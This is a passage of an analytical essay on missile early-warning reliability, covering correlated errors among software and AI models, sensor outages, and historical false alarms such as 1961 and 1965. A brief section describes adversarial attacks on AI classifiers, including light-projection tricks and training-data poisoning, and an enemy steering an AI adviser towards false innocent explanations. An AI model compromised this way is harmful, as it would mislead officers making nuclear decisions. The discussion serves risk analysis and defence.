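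The rest of the evidence concerns priorities. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses rapid response and says very little about false alarms. A director in the Rocket Force's research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, which in missile warning would be missed attacks. American military analysts did not share that emphasis.

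Some Chinese writers discuss false alarms. One, writing in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. But Richter and Tom find that specific proposals for reducing false alarms are mostly technical, and they suspect that the military prefers such fixes because political or procedural safeguards would slow its response.

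Richter and Tom would count three things as signs that separate checks survive: advisory use of fused results, a separate assessment for each type of sensor, and more talk among Chinese leaders about false alarms. They find few of these signs in Chinese military journals and discussions. This is weak evidence that the checks are missing, because China would probably keep its operating rules secret either way. China's interest in fusion is also weak evidence, since the American AI commission recommended fusion and the Pentagon's DIU is trying to buy it. The stress on speed is stronger evidence, because a military that puts speed first has a motive to drop a check that takes several minutes. The study makes a missing safeguard plausible, but calling it "likely", as the study does, seems a little strong.

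### Programs that check other programs

A government might run several programs and compare their answers, in case one misreads a recording. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the result. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million cases.

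Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption on a problem close to missile warning. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran each program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

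But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes came from gaps in knowledge of geometry, such as when more than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from the two universities also failed together, which suggests that parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

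Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and short programs, the longest about 1,000 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may still work, though less well than it would if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

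Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to AI systems that write software, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs good enough to enter the main test. At least two of these programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million test cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different AI systems in which each program failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

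Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but it could not remove an error that two of the three shared. The most common shared error was also geometrical. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

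More testing is unlikely to settle how independent two warning programs are. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

### Shared errors between AI models

Recent measurements, nearly all of them on large language models, give limited support to the idea that buying AI models from different companies makes their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Larger and more accurate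 models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. They converted the average correlation between the models' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number. These are their results for one set of 400 comparisons:

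| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three models in the third row come from three rival companies. Their error rate is 8 per cent and their correlation is 0.56, so when one is wrong, another will be wrong too about 60 per cent of the time. A second model's agreement can therefore multiply the odds that the first was right by no more than about 1.7. Adding weaker models made the group more independent but less accurate. A majority of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a majority of all 11.

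A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on each of 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

The best evidence on the other side is Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Liu had models from different developers solve problems separately and used their agreement to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method was 56.7 per cent accurate, compared with 36.7 per cent for a majority vote among one model's repeated attempts. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to those problems, but they did on 3 per cent of graduate science questions and 14 per cent of a broader set of multiple-choice questions,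 most with ten options.

Liu's explanation is that separate models make different mistakes, so they split their votes among the wrong answers but agree on the right one. This works well for mathematics, where a problem has countless wrong answers, but it would work less well for a missile alarm. If the only possible verdicts are "attack" and "no attack", any two programs that are wrong about the same alarm will give the same verdict.

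It is hard to tell in advance which models will make different errors. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026) had more success in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* with a measure of how differently 38 models compose text. On their measure of shared failure, where zero means chance level, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. The link was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

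None of these experiments tested software that classifies rocket plumes, so the percentages can't be applied to missile warning. The problem could well be worse there, because two contractors would probably have to train their software on recordings from the same few satellites and on similar simulations of an attack. Officers may also give too much weight to agreement between the two programs. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

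### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create shared errors on purpose. If satellite and radar reports pass through the same computer or message line, one intruder could alter both. In the accident of November 1979, false data led missile crews under the Great Plains to strap themselves into their chairs (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). An AI program downstream of an intruder would receive the same false data as everyone else. It could help only if it also received data by a route the intruder did not control.

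Decoys can deceive sensors that are working properly. A flare might imitate a rocket's heat, but it would not produce a warhead's radar track, so dual phenomenology makes deception harder. Deception is still possible, because a decoy rocket with a dummy warhead would give off real heat and return a real radar echo.

AI adds weaknesses of its own. Tamburrini describes an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign. People could barely notice the difference, but an AI system classified the sign as a 30 mph speed limit. An enemy could also "poison" a system by corrupting the examples from which it learns. Tamburrini says software patches can't remove either weakness, because both are inherent in current deep-learning methods. Two programs that learned from the same poisoned examples could make the same mistake at a moment the enemy chose.

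An attacker might prefer to make a true alarm look false. In their War on the Rocks article, Nuño and Standley imagine an enemy persuading American operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. The enemy might also cause a series of false alarms beforehand, so that operators would hesitate to declare another emergency. They compare this with the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when a radar in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese aircraft. An operator tested his equipment and found no fault, but headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The equipment check was correct but did not help, because the mistake was in headquarters' explanation of the signal. An AI adviser whose job is to suggest innocent explanations would be an obvious target for an enemy who wanted operators to believe a false one.

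Agreement between two corrupted sources is worse than no agreement. In the earlier peacetime example, an officer with a satellite alarm and no radar data would put the probability of an attack at 0.1 per cent and know that confirmation was missing. If an intruder has forged both alarms, they contain no information, and the correct probability is still about 1 in 10 million. An officer who trusts them will put it at 91 per cent and will probably stop looking for more evidence. An intruder can mislead the officer just as badly by hiding real detections. Two sensors that appeared to be working and detecting nothing would lower crisis odds of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million, even with missiles on the way.

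Officers can include the chance of forgery in their estimate, but even a small chance changes the result greatly. Suppose an intruder forges a double alarm once every 19 years on average, or in about one of every million ten-minute periods. The probability of an attack after both alarms then drops from 91 to about 9 per cent in peacetime, although both sensors are as accurate as before. This calculation still treats forgery as a random fault, but an intruder would choose when to act and might well choose a crisis, when officers would be most likely to believe a forged alarm.

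## When the second source is missing or destroyed

Officers are more likely to face an alarm that nothing confirms than a confirmation forged by an intruder. The missile may still be below the radar's horizon, the radar may have broken down, or an enemy may have hit it. Some countries never built a second kind of sensor, and others depend on an ally that may not share its data. All of these cases can look the same on a screen. In the earlier example, a working radar that detected nothing cut the odds of an attack a hundredfold, while an outage left them unchanged or raised them, so an officer needs to find out the cause quickly.

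| Cause of the blank | What an officer can know within minutes | Effect on the odds of an attack | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in view | When the radar should detect the missile | Almost none until then | More satellite data, a radar closer to the launch |
| Maintenance or a fault | Planned work at once, the cause of a fault perhaps later | None, if unconnected with an attack | Backup site, overlapping radar, voice reports |
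| Never built | Everything, years in advance | None | An ally's data, launch notices |
| Withheld by an ally | Very little, because it looks the same as no launch | Depends on trust in the ally | National radars, other allies |
| Destroyed | That the data stopped, and perhaps that staff heard an explosion | May raise them | Neighbouring radars, satellites |

### Before the missile comes into view

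Early in a real attack, radar screens should be blank. By the same simplified calculation, a radar directly beneath the 10,000 km least-energy path described earlier, 5,000 km from the launch site, could first detect the missile about six minutes after launch. That is roughly the distance from the Russian missile fields to Pituffik. An infrared satellite might report the missile within the first minute or two. Until the radar could detect a missile, the satellite's alarm would be unconfirmed whether it was true or false.

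An officer can at least find out how long to wait for radar confirmation. Software can use the launch point and heading in the satellite data to calculate when each radar should first detect the missile. The result is a range of times, because a flatter path would delay detection. If a working radar detects nothing, that is strong evidence against an attack only after the range has ended.

With short-range missiles, the wait for confirmation can last most of the flight. When five missiles hit Kyiv on 12 October 2026, Ukrainian radars detected them only during the attack, according to UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026).

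### Breakdowns and backup modes

A gap in the data is easiest to interpret when planned maintenance causes it, because officers know about it beforehand. A gap caused by a fault is harder to interpret because the data may stop well before anyone knows why.

SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, requires units in the theatre warning system to report such gaps. As Hayes describes it, when a change in a unit's capability lasts, or seems likely to last, more than two minutes, the unit must immediately report the outage, its cause and the estimated time of return to service. The missile warning centre then tells the affected regional commands how capable the whole system is. Each unit rates itself by the worst of three things: its sensor, its processor and its communications. A perfect sensor with a failed data line therefore gets the same rating as a failed sensor, which makes sense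 because its readings reach nobody.

The two-minute rule applies to theatre warning, and the passages Hayes quotes contain no equivalent for strategic warning. The strategic colour ratings record how much of the threat area a type of sensor covers, but not why coverage has fallen. The radar rating would drop to yellow whether technicians had switched off a site for repairs or a missile had hit it.

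Some outages are deliberate. A theatre unit with a fault that produces false reports must prevent further releases, if necessary by disabling its own transmission equipment until the fault is fixed. Other users then lose a sensor that would have misled them. Under the rules for conference calls, if a participant does not answer when polled, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next. The instruction warns crews to expect no response from some users, particularly during real events.

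The Mission Control Station and a survivable counterpart are the two main ground sites that process satellite data for strategic warning. If both completely lose the ability to process and send warnings, a "contingency mission" begins. It has preset rules for releasing reports and classifying missiles, and set times for reporting by voice, but the details are blacked out in the released copy. The instruction also defines "voice tell", in which sensor crews read out their data in a fixed format because the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground centre, have failed. Hayes infers that roving officers called "walkers" may carry information between consoles. Voice reports are slow and leave out most of what a sensor records, but they keep the sources separate because the listener knows which crew is speaking.

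The instruction is written for a nuclear war in which warning gets worse, and it sets requirements for how that happens. "Survivable" parts of the system keep reporting until an attack physically destroys them, though perhaps more slowly than in peacetime. "Endurable" parts must last through every phase of a conflict, with "predictable and graceful performance degradation" as conditions become more hostile. This means they lose quality step by step instead of failing all at once. Hayes takes it to mean that leaders would still get accurate and unambiguous information, but it would arrive more slowly and less often, and its quality would be lower.

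Those aims conflict once a whole type of sensor is lost. A system without its radars can still issue satellite alarms in the usual format and at the usual speed, but each alarm is much weaker evidence than one confirmed by radar. Graceful degradation is useful only if the people receiving the alarms know which sensors have been lost.

Ordinary accidents have caused serious outages at Strategic Command. Hayes cites 2011 testimony by its commander, General Robert Kehler, that two water pipes had burst at the headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011, causing significant system outages and displacing staff for several days. Old fans in the building had also caught fire about once a month until 2010. The command moved to a new centre in 2018, and less than a year later the Missouri River flooded much of the base. The more often equipment fails by itself, the more likely it is that a failure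 during an alarm is another accident.

### Satellites that nobody built or replaced

A country that has never had a second kind of sensor always lacks a second reading, so a missing reading is not evidence of an attack. Its officers can plan around this gap, but they can't fill it at short notice.

UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work, and can Europe replace the U.S* (2026) reports that Europe has strong radars, including Fylingdales, but no satellite system of its own for detecting launches. France and Germany are developing one called JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout). Until JEWEL works, a European officer cut off from American data would have to rely on radar alone.

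Russia apparently had no working early-warning satellite for most of 2015. By independent analysts' accounts, its last geostationary warning satellite failed in 2014. Two older satellites in elongated orbits, which could observe the American missile fields for only part of each day, stopped working around the end of that year. Russia launched the first replacement, from a series called Tundra, in November 2015.

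The gap left Russia with less warning time and no satellite confirmation. The first sign of a missile from Montana would have come from the radar at Olenegorsk, about ten minutes after launch. If the radar had raised a false alarm, Russian officers would have had no infrared data to check it against. They could still have compared one radar with another where their coverage overlapped, counted the missiles and considered the political situation.

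Russia had launched six Tundra satellites by the end of 2022. Observers who follow their orbits think some have since failed, because those satellites no longer make the small manoeuvres that keep them on course. The number still working in late 2026 is uncertain, and Russia publishes little about them. A partial constellation is harder to interpret than none because its coverage may change from hour to hour, so officers need to know whether any satellite was watching the supposed launch site.

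### A warning that an ally did not pass on

The Kyiv attack of 12 October 2026 shows how little a country can infer when an ally sends no warning. Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026) reports that five missiles from the S-400 air-defence system struck shortly after 10 p.m., before sirens and phone alerts sounded. Two people died and nine were injured, according to UA.News. Ukraine relies on American satellites to detect such launches, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that its partners had sent no warning. The missiles were conventional, and the missing source was the one that normally reports first.

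The cause is disputed. A senior Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that the Americans said they had not seen the launch. The Ukrainian Air Force blamed a technical glitch on the partners' side. CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* dates the barrage that came without warning to early on 13 October. It cites sources who say that American officials blamed "bad weather" and that Ukrainian officials did not believe them. The sources thought the United States might have withheld the warning on purpose.

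Washington had a motive for a deliberate interruption, since it had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine ended its strikes on Russian energy sites. Focus.ua's *Критические 90 секунд на перехват "Искандера"* (on the "critical 90 seconds" for intercepting an Iskander missile) reports that the United States had previously suspended intelligence sharing in March 2025 and resumed it on 11 March. The warning system appeared to be working again by about 3 a.m. on 14 October, which is equally consistent with a deliberate interruption and a change in the weather.

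Other evidence suggests a failure to detect the launch. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, told the Kyiv Independent that dense and unusually high cloud could impair infrared detection. Zelensky's adviser Sergey Beskrestnov said partners had failed to record S-400 launches before. CBS News describes a lapse earlier in 2026, when the Americans said they had needed to concentrate on the Middle East. President Trump and Ukraine's foreign minister both said that intelligence sharing had continued, and the Kyiv Independent found no evidence of a decision to withhold the warning. No public evidence rules out either explanation, but the earlier lapses make an unintended failure quite plausible.

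UA.News points out that settling the question would require knowing when the sensors detected the launch, when the system generated a warning and when the warning reached Ukraine's military. An officer in Kyiv had none of these times and could not have distinguished a launch the Americans missed from one they kept quiet about or from no launch at all.

Distrust makes an ally's silence weaker evidence that there was no launch, even when the ally is honest. Suppose an ally that shares everything would report 95 per cent of launches. Its silence then divides the odds of a launch by 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the ally is withholding warnings, silence divides the odds by only about seven, and if there is a 50 per cent chance, by less than two. A regular message confirming that the link works would rule out a broken line, but not a decision by the ally to withhold a particular warning.

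### Radars damaged in war

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning sites. A satellite image taken on 23 May shows significant damage to a south-west-facing radar at one of them, Armavir in southern Russia. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reproduces the image. A few days later, a drone reportedly reached the other site, a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukraine, but there is much less public evidence of damage there. Both sites mainly cover the south, so neither is Russia's main source of warning about American land-based missiles, which would come over the Arctic. But a radar that covers the south is more useful to Russia when it has few warning satellites.

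Iran hit a similar target, the AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar, on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with the United States and Israel. The radar is a large fixed installation related to the American radars at Fylingdales and Pituffik. TWZ reports that Planet Labs satellite images show damage to at least one of its three faces and signs of a possible fire. Iran claimed to have destroyed the radar completely, but the images do not show that. Closer photographs that appeared in April suggested more damage. The Aviationist (2026) concluded that even these could not establish whether the radar still partly worked or how long repairs would take, and noted that no government had made an official statement about the damage.

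The Qatar radar, which Qatar bought from the United States, provides regional warning as part of a network that protects the Gulf states and American forces there. Losing it could reduce coverage and tracking quality in the region, although other sensors overlap with it. The loss would not remove the radar check on warnings of a Russian attack on North America.

Counting damaged faces gives only a rough idea of the loss. Three faces cover the full circle, so each covers about 120 degrees. If only one stopped working, the radar would keep two-thirds of its view and might detect a missile crossing the lost sector late or not at all. But the faces may share power, cooling or computers, so damage to one could stop all three. TWZ warns that a drone with an explosive the size of a grenade could disable a large array for a very long time.

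Crews at a damaged site can report an explosion or fire within minutes if they survive and their communications work, but people elsewhere may take days to find out what happened. Analysts published the satellite image of the Qatar damage on 3 March, three days after the attack. Early reports can also be wrong about the target. When a drone hit a large dome at the American naval base in Bahrain, people claimed that Iran had damaged a missile-defence radar, but later imagery indicated that the targets were satellite communications terminals.

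A destroyed radar differs from a broken one mainly because it stays out of service longer. TWZ says that radars of this kind take years to procure. In the earlier example, the satellites raised about five false alarms a year. If a radar is down 1 per cent of the time for maintenance, one of those alarms will coincide with an outage about once in 20 years. If the radar takes two years to replace, about ten false alarms will occur with no radar to check them. TWZ also says that fewer radars mean fewer ways to check that a track is not a false positive. A separate danger is that the loss could look like the opening move of a larger attack.

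### A nuclear explosion in orbit

Destroying radars one at a time takes many strikes, but a nuclear weapon in orbit could disable many satellites at once. In its 2026 space report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assesses that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, and that such a weapon could cause the sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

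A nuclear explosion in space can damage satellites in two ways, Kari Bingen, a space specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains in CSIS's *Nukes in Space* (2025). Satellites with a direct line of sight to the explosion receive a burst of radiation almost at once, which can ruin their electronics. The Earth's magnetic field also traps radiation in belts around the planet, and satellites that pass through them accumulate damage over time. An explosion in space can also affect systems on the ground. In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, which disrupted power and radio communications in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away.

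A higher explosion has more satellites in its line of sight. At 400 km, this would include about 13 per cent of satellites orbiting at 550 km, if evenly spread around the globe. At 2,000 km, where Bingen says Russia was believed to be testing some sort of nuclear device, the share would be about 28 per cent. Some of these satellites would survive, because the radiation weakens with the square of the distance, but the trapped radiation would damage others later. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) gives an expert estimate that a third of all satellites in low orbit would stop working within hours or days.

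A nuclear explosion in low orbit would not necessarily blind the present American warning system. Most American missile-warning satellites are far above low orbit. A geostationary satellite directly above an explosion at 2,000 km would be nearly 34,000 km from it and would receive about 1/1,100 of the direct radiation that would reach a satellite 1,000 km away. Bingen also lists missile-warning satellites among those the American government would pay to harden against a nuclear explosion.

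According to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite*, the DIA report notes that an explosion could target medium or geosynchronous orbits as well as low orbit. An attack on the GPS satellites in medium orbit could also remove many of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The report also describes directed-energy weapons that can temporarily blind surveillance satellites. This could at first look like a fault.

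The United States is adding missile-tracking satellites in lower orbits. A large network of them can survive the loss of a few, but a nuclear explosion could disable the whole network. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that American plans for space-based missile defence give Russia a growing incentive to use nuclear weapons against such networks.

Dual phenomenology offers less protection here than against a false alarm, because one weapon could disable both the infrared sensors and the radars even though they rely on different physical effects. An explosion high above the atmosphere also sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which Bingen compares to a power surge. The pulse could cut a radar station's power or communications just as the satellites were failing.

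Officers would probably realise within minutes that something unusual had happened, because satellites belonging to several operators would fail at about the same time. Any surviving detonation sensors might record the explosion. Under SI 534-16, the head of Strategic Command assesses both attacks on American spacecraft and nuclear explosions above the atmosphere. Officers would find it harder to establish who was responsible, or whether missiles were on their way.

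The American Foreign Policy Council tested the government's options in two workshops in May 2025 with former officials and people from the satellite industry. The resulting report, *Space Nuclear Weapons Analysis*, divides the problem into detecting a weapon, managing threats to use it and recovering from an explosion. Military Times summarises the results. In a scenario about a satellite suspected of carrying a nuclear weapon, American tools were too weak to confirm what it carried, and the participants saw a high risk of premature escalation. In two scenarios that ended in an explosion, one in low orbit and one in geostationary orbit, they found no existing capability to recover. The results depend on the scenarios the designers chose, so they are better evidence of gaps in planning than of how a real crisis would go.

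Russia denies having any such programme. In November 2026 German media reported that Western intelligence services believed a satellite called Sputnik-S, carrying a nuclear warhead, was ready near Moscow. The services had warned early that month that Russia could launch it within 60 days, according to Meduza. The Russian embassy in Germany called the accusations propaganda, and the Kremlin's spokesman said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously. The foreign ministry called them "absurd fabrications", according to Fakti.bg's *Zakharova Rejects Claims of Russian Nuclear Weapon in Space* (2026), which notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit.

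Some of these claims are better supported than others. The DIA has published its assessment that Russia is developing the satellite, but the report that it is finished and could soon fly comes from unnamed intelligence and military sources. The denials are weak evidence, because Russia would presumably deny the programme whether or not it existed. In Deutschlandfunk's *Satellit mit Atomsprengkopf?* (2026), the German security analyst Nico Lange says he regards the affair as psychological warfare and points out that similar reports have appeared for years.

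### What software does with a blank

Engineers have to decide in advance what a program will do when a sensor sends no data. The Pentagon has not published its rules for strategic warning software, but the usual methods in statistics and machine learning offer three choices. The program can report the alarm as unconfirmed, give more weight to the remaining sensor, or predict the missing data.

Before any of these, the program must detect that the data are missing. If it stores an empty field as zero, it will count missing data as zero missiles. In the earlier example, it would treat a dead radar as a working one that had detected nothing, and wrongly lower the odds of an attack a hundredfold.

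Suppose the satellites in that example raise an alarm in peacetime, when the prior odds of an attack are 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that the radar that should check the alarm broke down a week ago for reasons unrelated to an attack. The correct probability of an attack is then 0.1 per cent, the same as for the satellite alarm alone.

A program that reports "unconfirmed" would show the satellite alarm, mark the radar as having no data and give the 0.1 per cent estimate. Ideally it would also show when and why the radar stopped. This output describes the evidence most accurately, but the officer must still judge whether the alarm is real. If the radar is out of service for two years, every alarm will carry the same label, and officers may stop noticing it. If the system also needed confirmation before it could declare an attack, it would miss any attack that came while the radar was out.

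Reweighting can hide the radar's absence by giving an unconfirmed alarm the same score as a confirmed one. Suppose the program averages a satellite score and a radar score, each from 0 to 10, and reports high confidence at 8 or above. The satellite gives this alarm a 9. If a working radar also gave it a 9, the average would be 9, and if the radar gave it a 0, the average would be 4.5. With no radar score, the program gives the satellite all the weight, so the result is again 9 and the program reports high confidence.

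Reweighting is reasonable when the program is estimating a quantity, such as a missile's position, because one sensor can supply the estimate with a larger margin of error. But reweighting cannot replace a missing confirmation. A program that used Bayes' rule would give the absent radar a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability at 0.1 per cent.

A program that replaces the missing radar reading with a prediction can push the probability too high or too low. If it has learned from real missile flights, in which radar nearly always confirmed the satellite report, it will predict that the radar would have detected the missile. Treating that prediction as a reading multiplies the odds by another 9,900 and raises the probability from 0.1 to 91 per cent without any new observation. If the program has learned from all satellite alarms, most of them false, it will predict a blank radar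 screen, and treating that as a reading lowers the probability to 0.001 per cent.

| Treatment of the missing radar | Peacetime (prior odds 1 in 10 million) | Rising tension (prior odds 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Report as unconfirmed | 0.1% | 9% |
| Give the satellite score all the weight | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Predict a detection and count it as real | 91% | 99.9% |
| Predict no detection and count it as real | 0.001% | 0.1% |

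A correct prediction would include both possible radar results. After the satellite alarm, a working radar would have about a 0.11 per cent chance of raising an alarm too. The probability of an attack would be 91 per cent if it did and 0.001 per cent if it did not. Weighting these probabilities by the chance of each result gives 0.1 per cent, the same as after the satellite alarm alone, so the prediction adds no information.

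Prediction is appropriate in tracking when a radar loses an object for a few seconds. Software can continue the track from the object's last position and speed, which works well for a while because a warhead coasting through space follows a predictable path. The uncertainty grows with time. If the measured speed is wrong by 10 metres per second, the predicted position will be wrong by roughly 6 km after ten minutes. The calculation also assumes that the object exists, which is what is in doubt when an alarm needs confirming.

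Machine learning adds another difficulty. Engineers can prepare a program for missing data by randomly hiding some of its inputs during training. The program then learns to work with one sensor, but it also learns that missing data is unrelated to an attack, because the gaps in training were random. That assumption is good when a burst pipe caused the outage, but it could be badly wrong when an enemy has just bombed a radar or a hundred satellites have failed within minutes of each other. The program can treat these cases differently only if it receives the cause of the outage as an input, and in the first minutes the crew at the site may not know the cause themselves.

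## When lost contact is itself taken as a sign of attack

Software trained on data with random gaps can overlook an attack on a sensor, while officers are prone to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Military planners have long assumed that an enemy would begin a war by destroying sensors and cutting communications, so when a radar and its communication lines go dead together, officers may conclude that an attack has begun. Engineers have built this inference into a few fail-deadly systems, in which loss of contact or command makes retaliation more likely.

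### When the inference is sound

The single radar outage in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 500. Two outages at once can be much stronger evidence of an attack, but only if accidents would rarely cause both. Suppose two communication links each fail by accident in one of every 1,000 ten-minute periods, and an attacker would cut both half the time. If the accidental failures are independent, both links will be down together by accident in only one period in a million, so a double outage has a likelihood ratio of 500,000. If both links run through one relay station that fails in one period in 1,000, the ratio is only about 500. During a crisis, with prior odds of 1 in 100,000, the probability of an attack after the double outage is 83 per cent if the failures are independent and 0.5 per cent if the links share the relay, although the outage would look the same to the officers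 on duty.

An attacker might also leave the radars alone. If the attacker's missiles need 30 minutes to arrive, destroying a radar at the start would only alert the defender. Blinding a radar makes more sense just before the main strike, or when the attacker can make it look like a fault. The radar's last readings can help rule out some causes, because a long-range missile aimed at a warning radar would normally cross its field of view. If the radar detected nothing before contact was lost, such a missile probably did not hit it, though sabotage or a low-flying cruise missile could have knocked it out.

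One natural cause can disturb several sensors at once and look like a coordinated attack. On 23 May 1967, a solar storm interfered with the northern warning radars. According to National Geographic, officers at SAC's underground command post near Omaha had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or a Soviet trick to hide an attack. Delores Knipp, a space physicist who reconstructed the event, told CBS News that space weather officers with NORAD were trying to convince their superiors that the sun was responsible while SAC was preparing more aircraft for launch. The space weather officers could show, with no new information about Soviet missiles, that the interference was likely even if there was no attack, which made it weaker evidence of one.

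### Dead lines to Colorado Springs, November 1961

The best-known case occurred before dawn on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star article (Fryklund, 1962), made it public four months later. At SAC headquarters in Omaha, a signal board indicated that something had gone wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the northern radars that included Thule. Officers knew that an enemy might destroy these radars first. They tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, where NORAD was based, but those lines were dead too.

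An attack seemed unlikely, because intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations and judged that the Soviet Union had only enough weapons to wound the United States and ensure its own destruction. An equipment failure also seemed unlikely, because SAC had redundant circuits that in theory could not all fail at once. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the alert bombers to move to their runways, but not to take off, without waiting for an explanation. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and officers soon learned that Thule and Colorado Springs were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving to be safe, and 12½ minutes after Power's first order, half its bomber force was ready to take off.

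*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history by Ray, describes two separate routes from Thule to Colorado Springs. One used an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then a chain of microwave relays. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador, and had become fully operational only ten weeks before the incident. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, where NORAD processed the data and sent them on to SAC's display, so the duplicate routes could not protect SAC against a break between Colorado and Nebraska.

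The break occurred where the supposedly separate lines between the two headquarters met. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, in a list of mishaps based largely on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, says that the lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the break to a switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T. Fryklund reported that the Pentagon would not reveal the exact cause, but he too wrote that the backup lines had met at a single point, and that engineers had since separated them.

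According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC radioed a B-52 circling near Thule, and its crew called the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. The radio signals got through because they did not pass through Colorado. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber and implies that SAC ruled out an attack once the lines were restored. Both accounts could be right if the crew answered while the lines were still down.

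The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung overstates the case by saying that only the bomber's message averted a response. Fryklund explains that even if Power had sent his aircraft up, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation wrongly includes Fylingdales among the radars that SAC lost contact with. According to Ray, that site did not begin operating until September 1963.

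### A crash that could have looked like an attack

The bomber near Thule was one way to tell a broken line from a destroyed base. Another was a network of bomb alarms near military sites and cities. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, each alarm was designed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and send a red signal before the blast could destroy the alarm. Command posts saw a green signal if the alarm was working and a yellow one if it had failed or lost contact.

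A power failure across the north-eastern United States in November 1965 should have turned every alarm in the area yellow. But circuit errors made two alarms in different cities show red, as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

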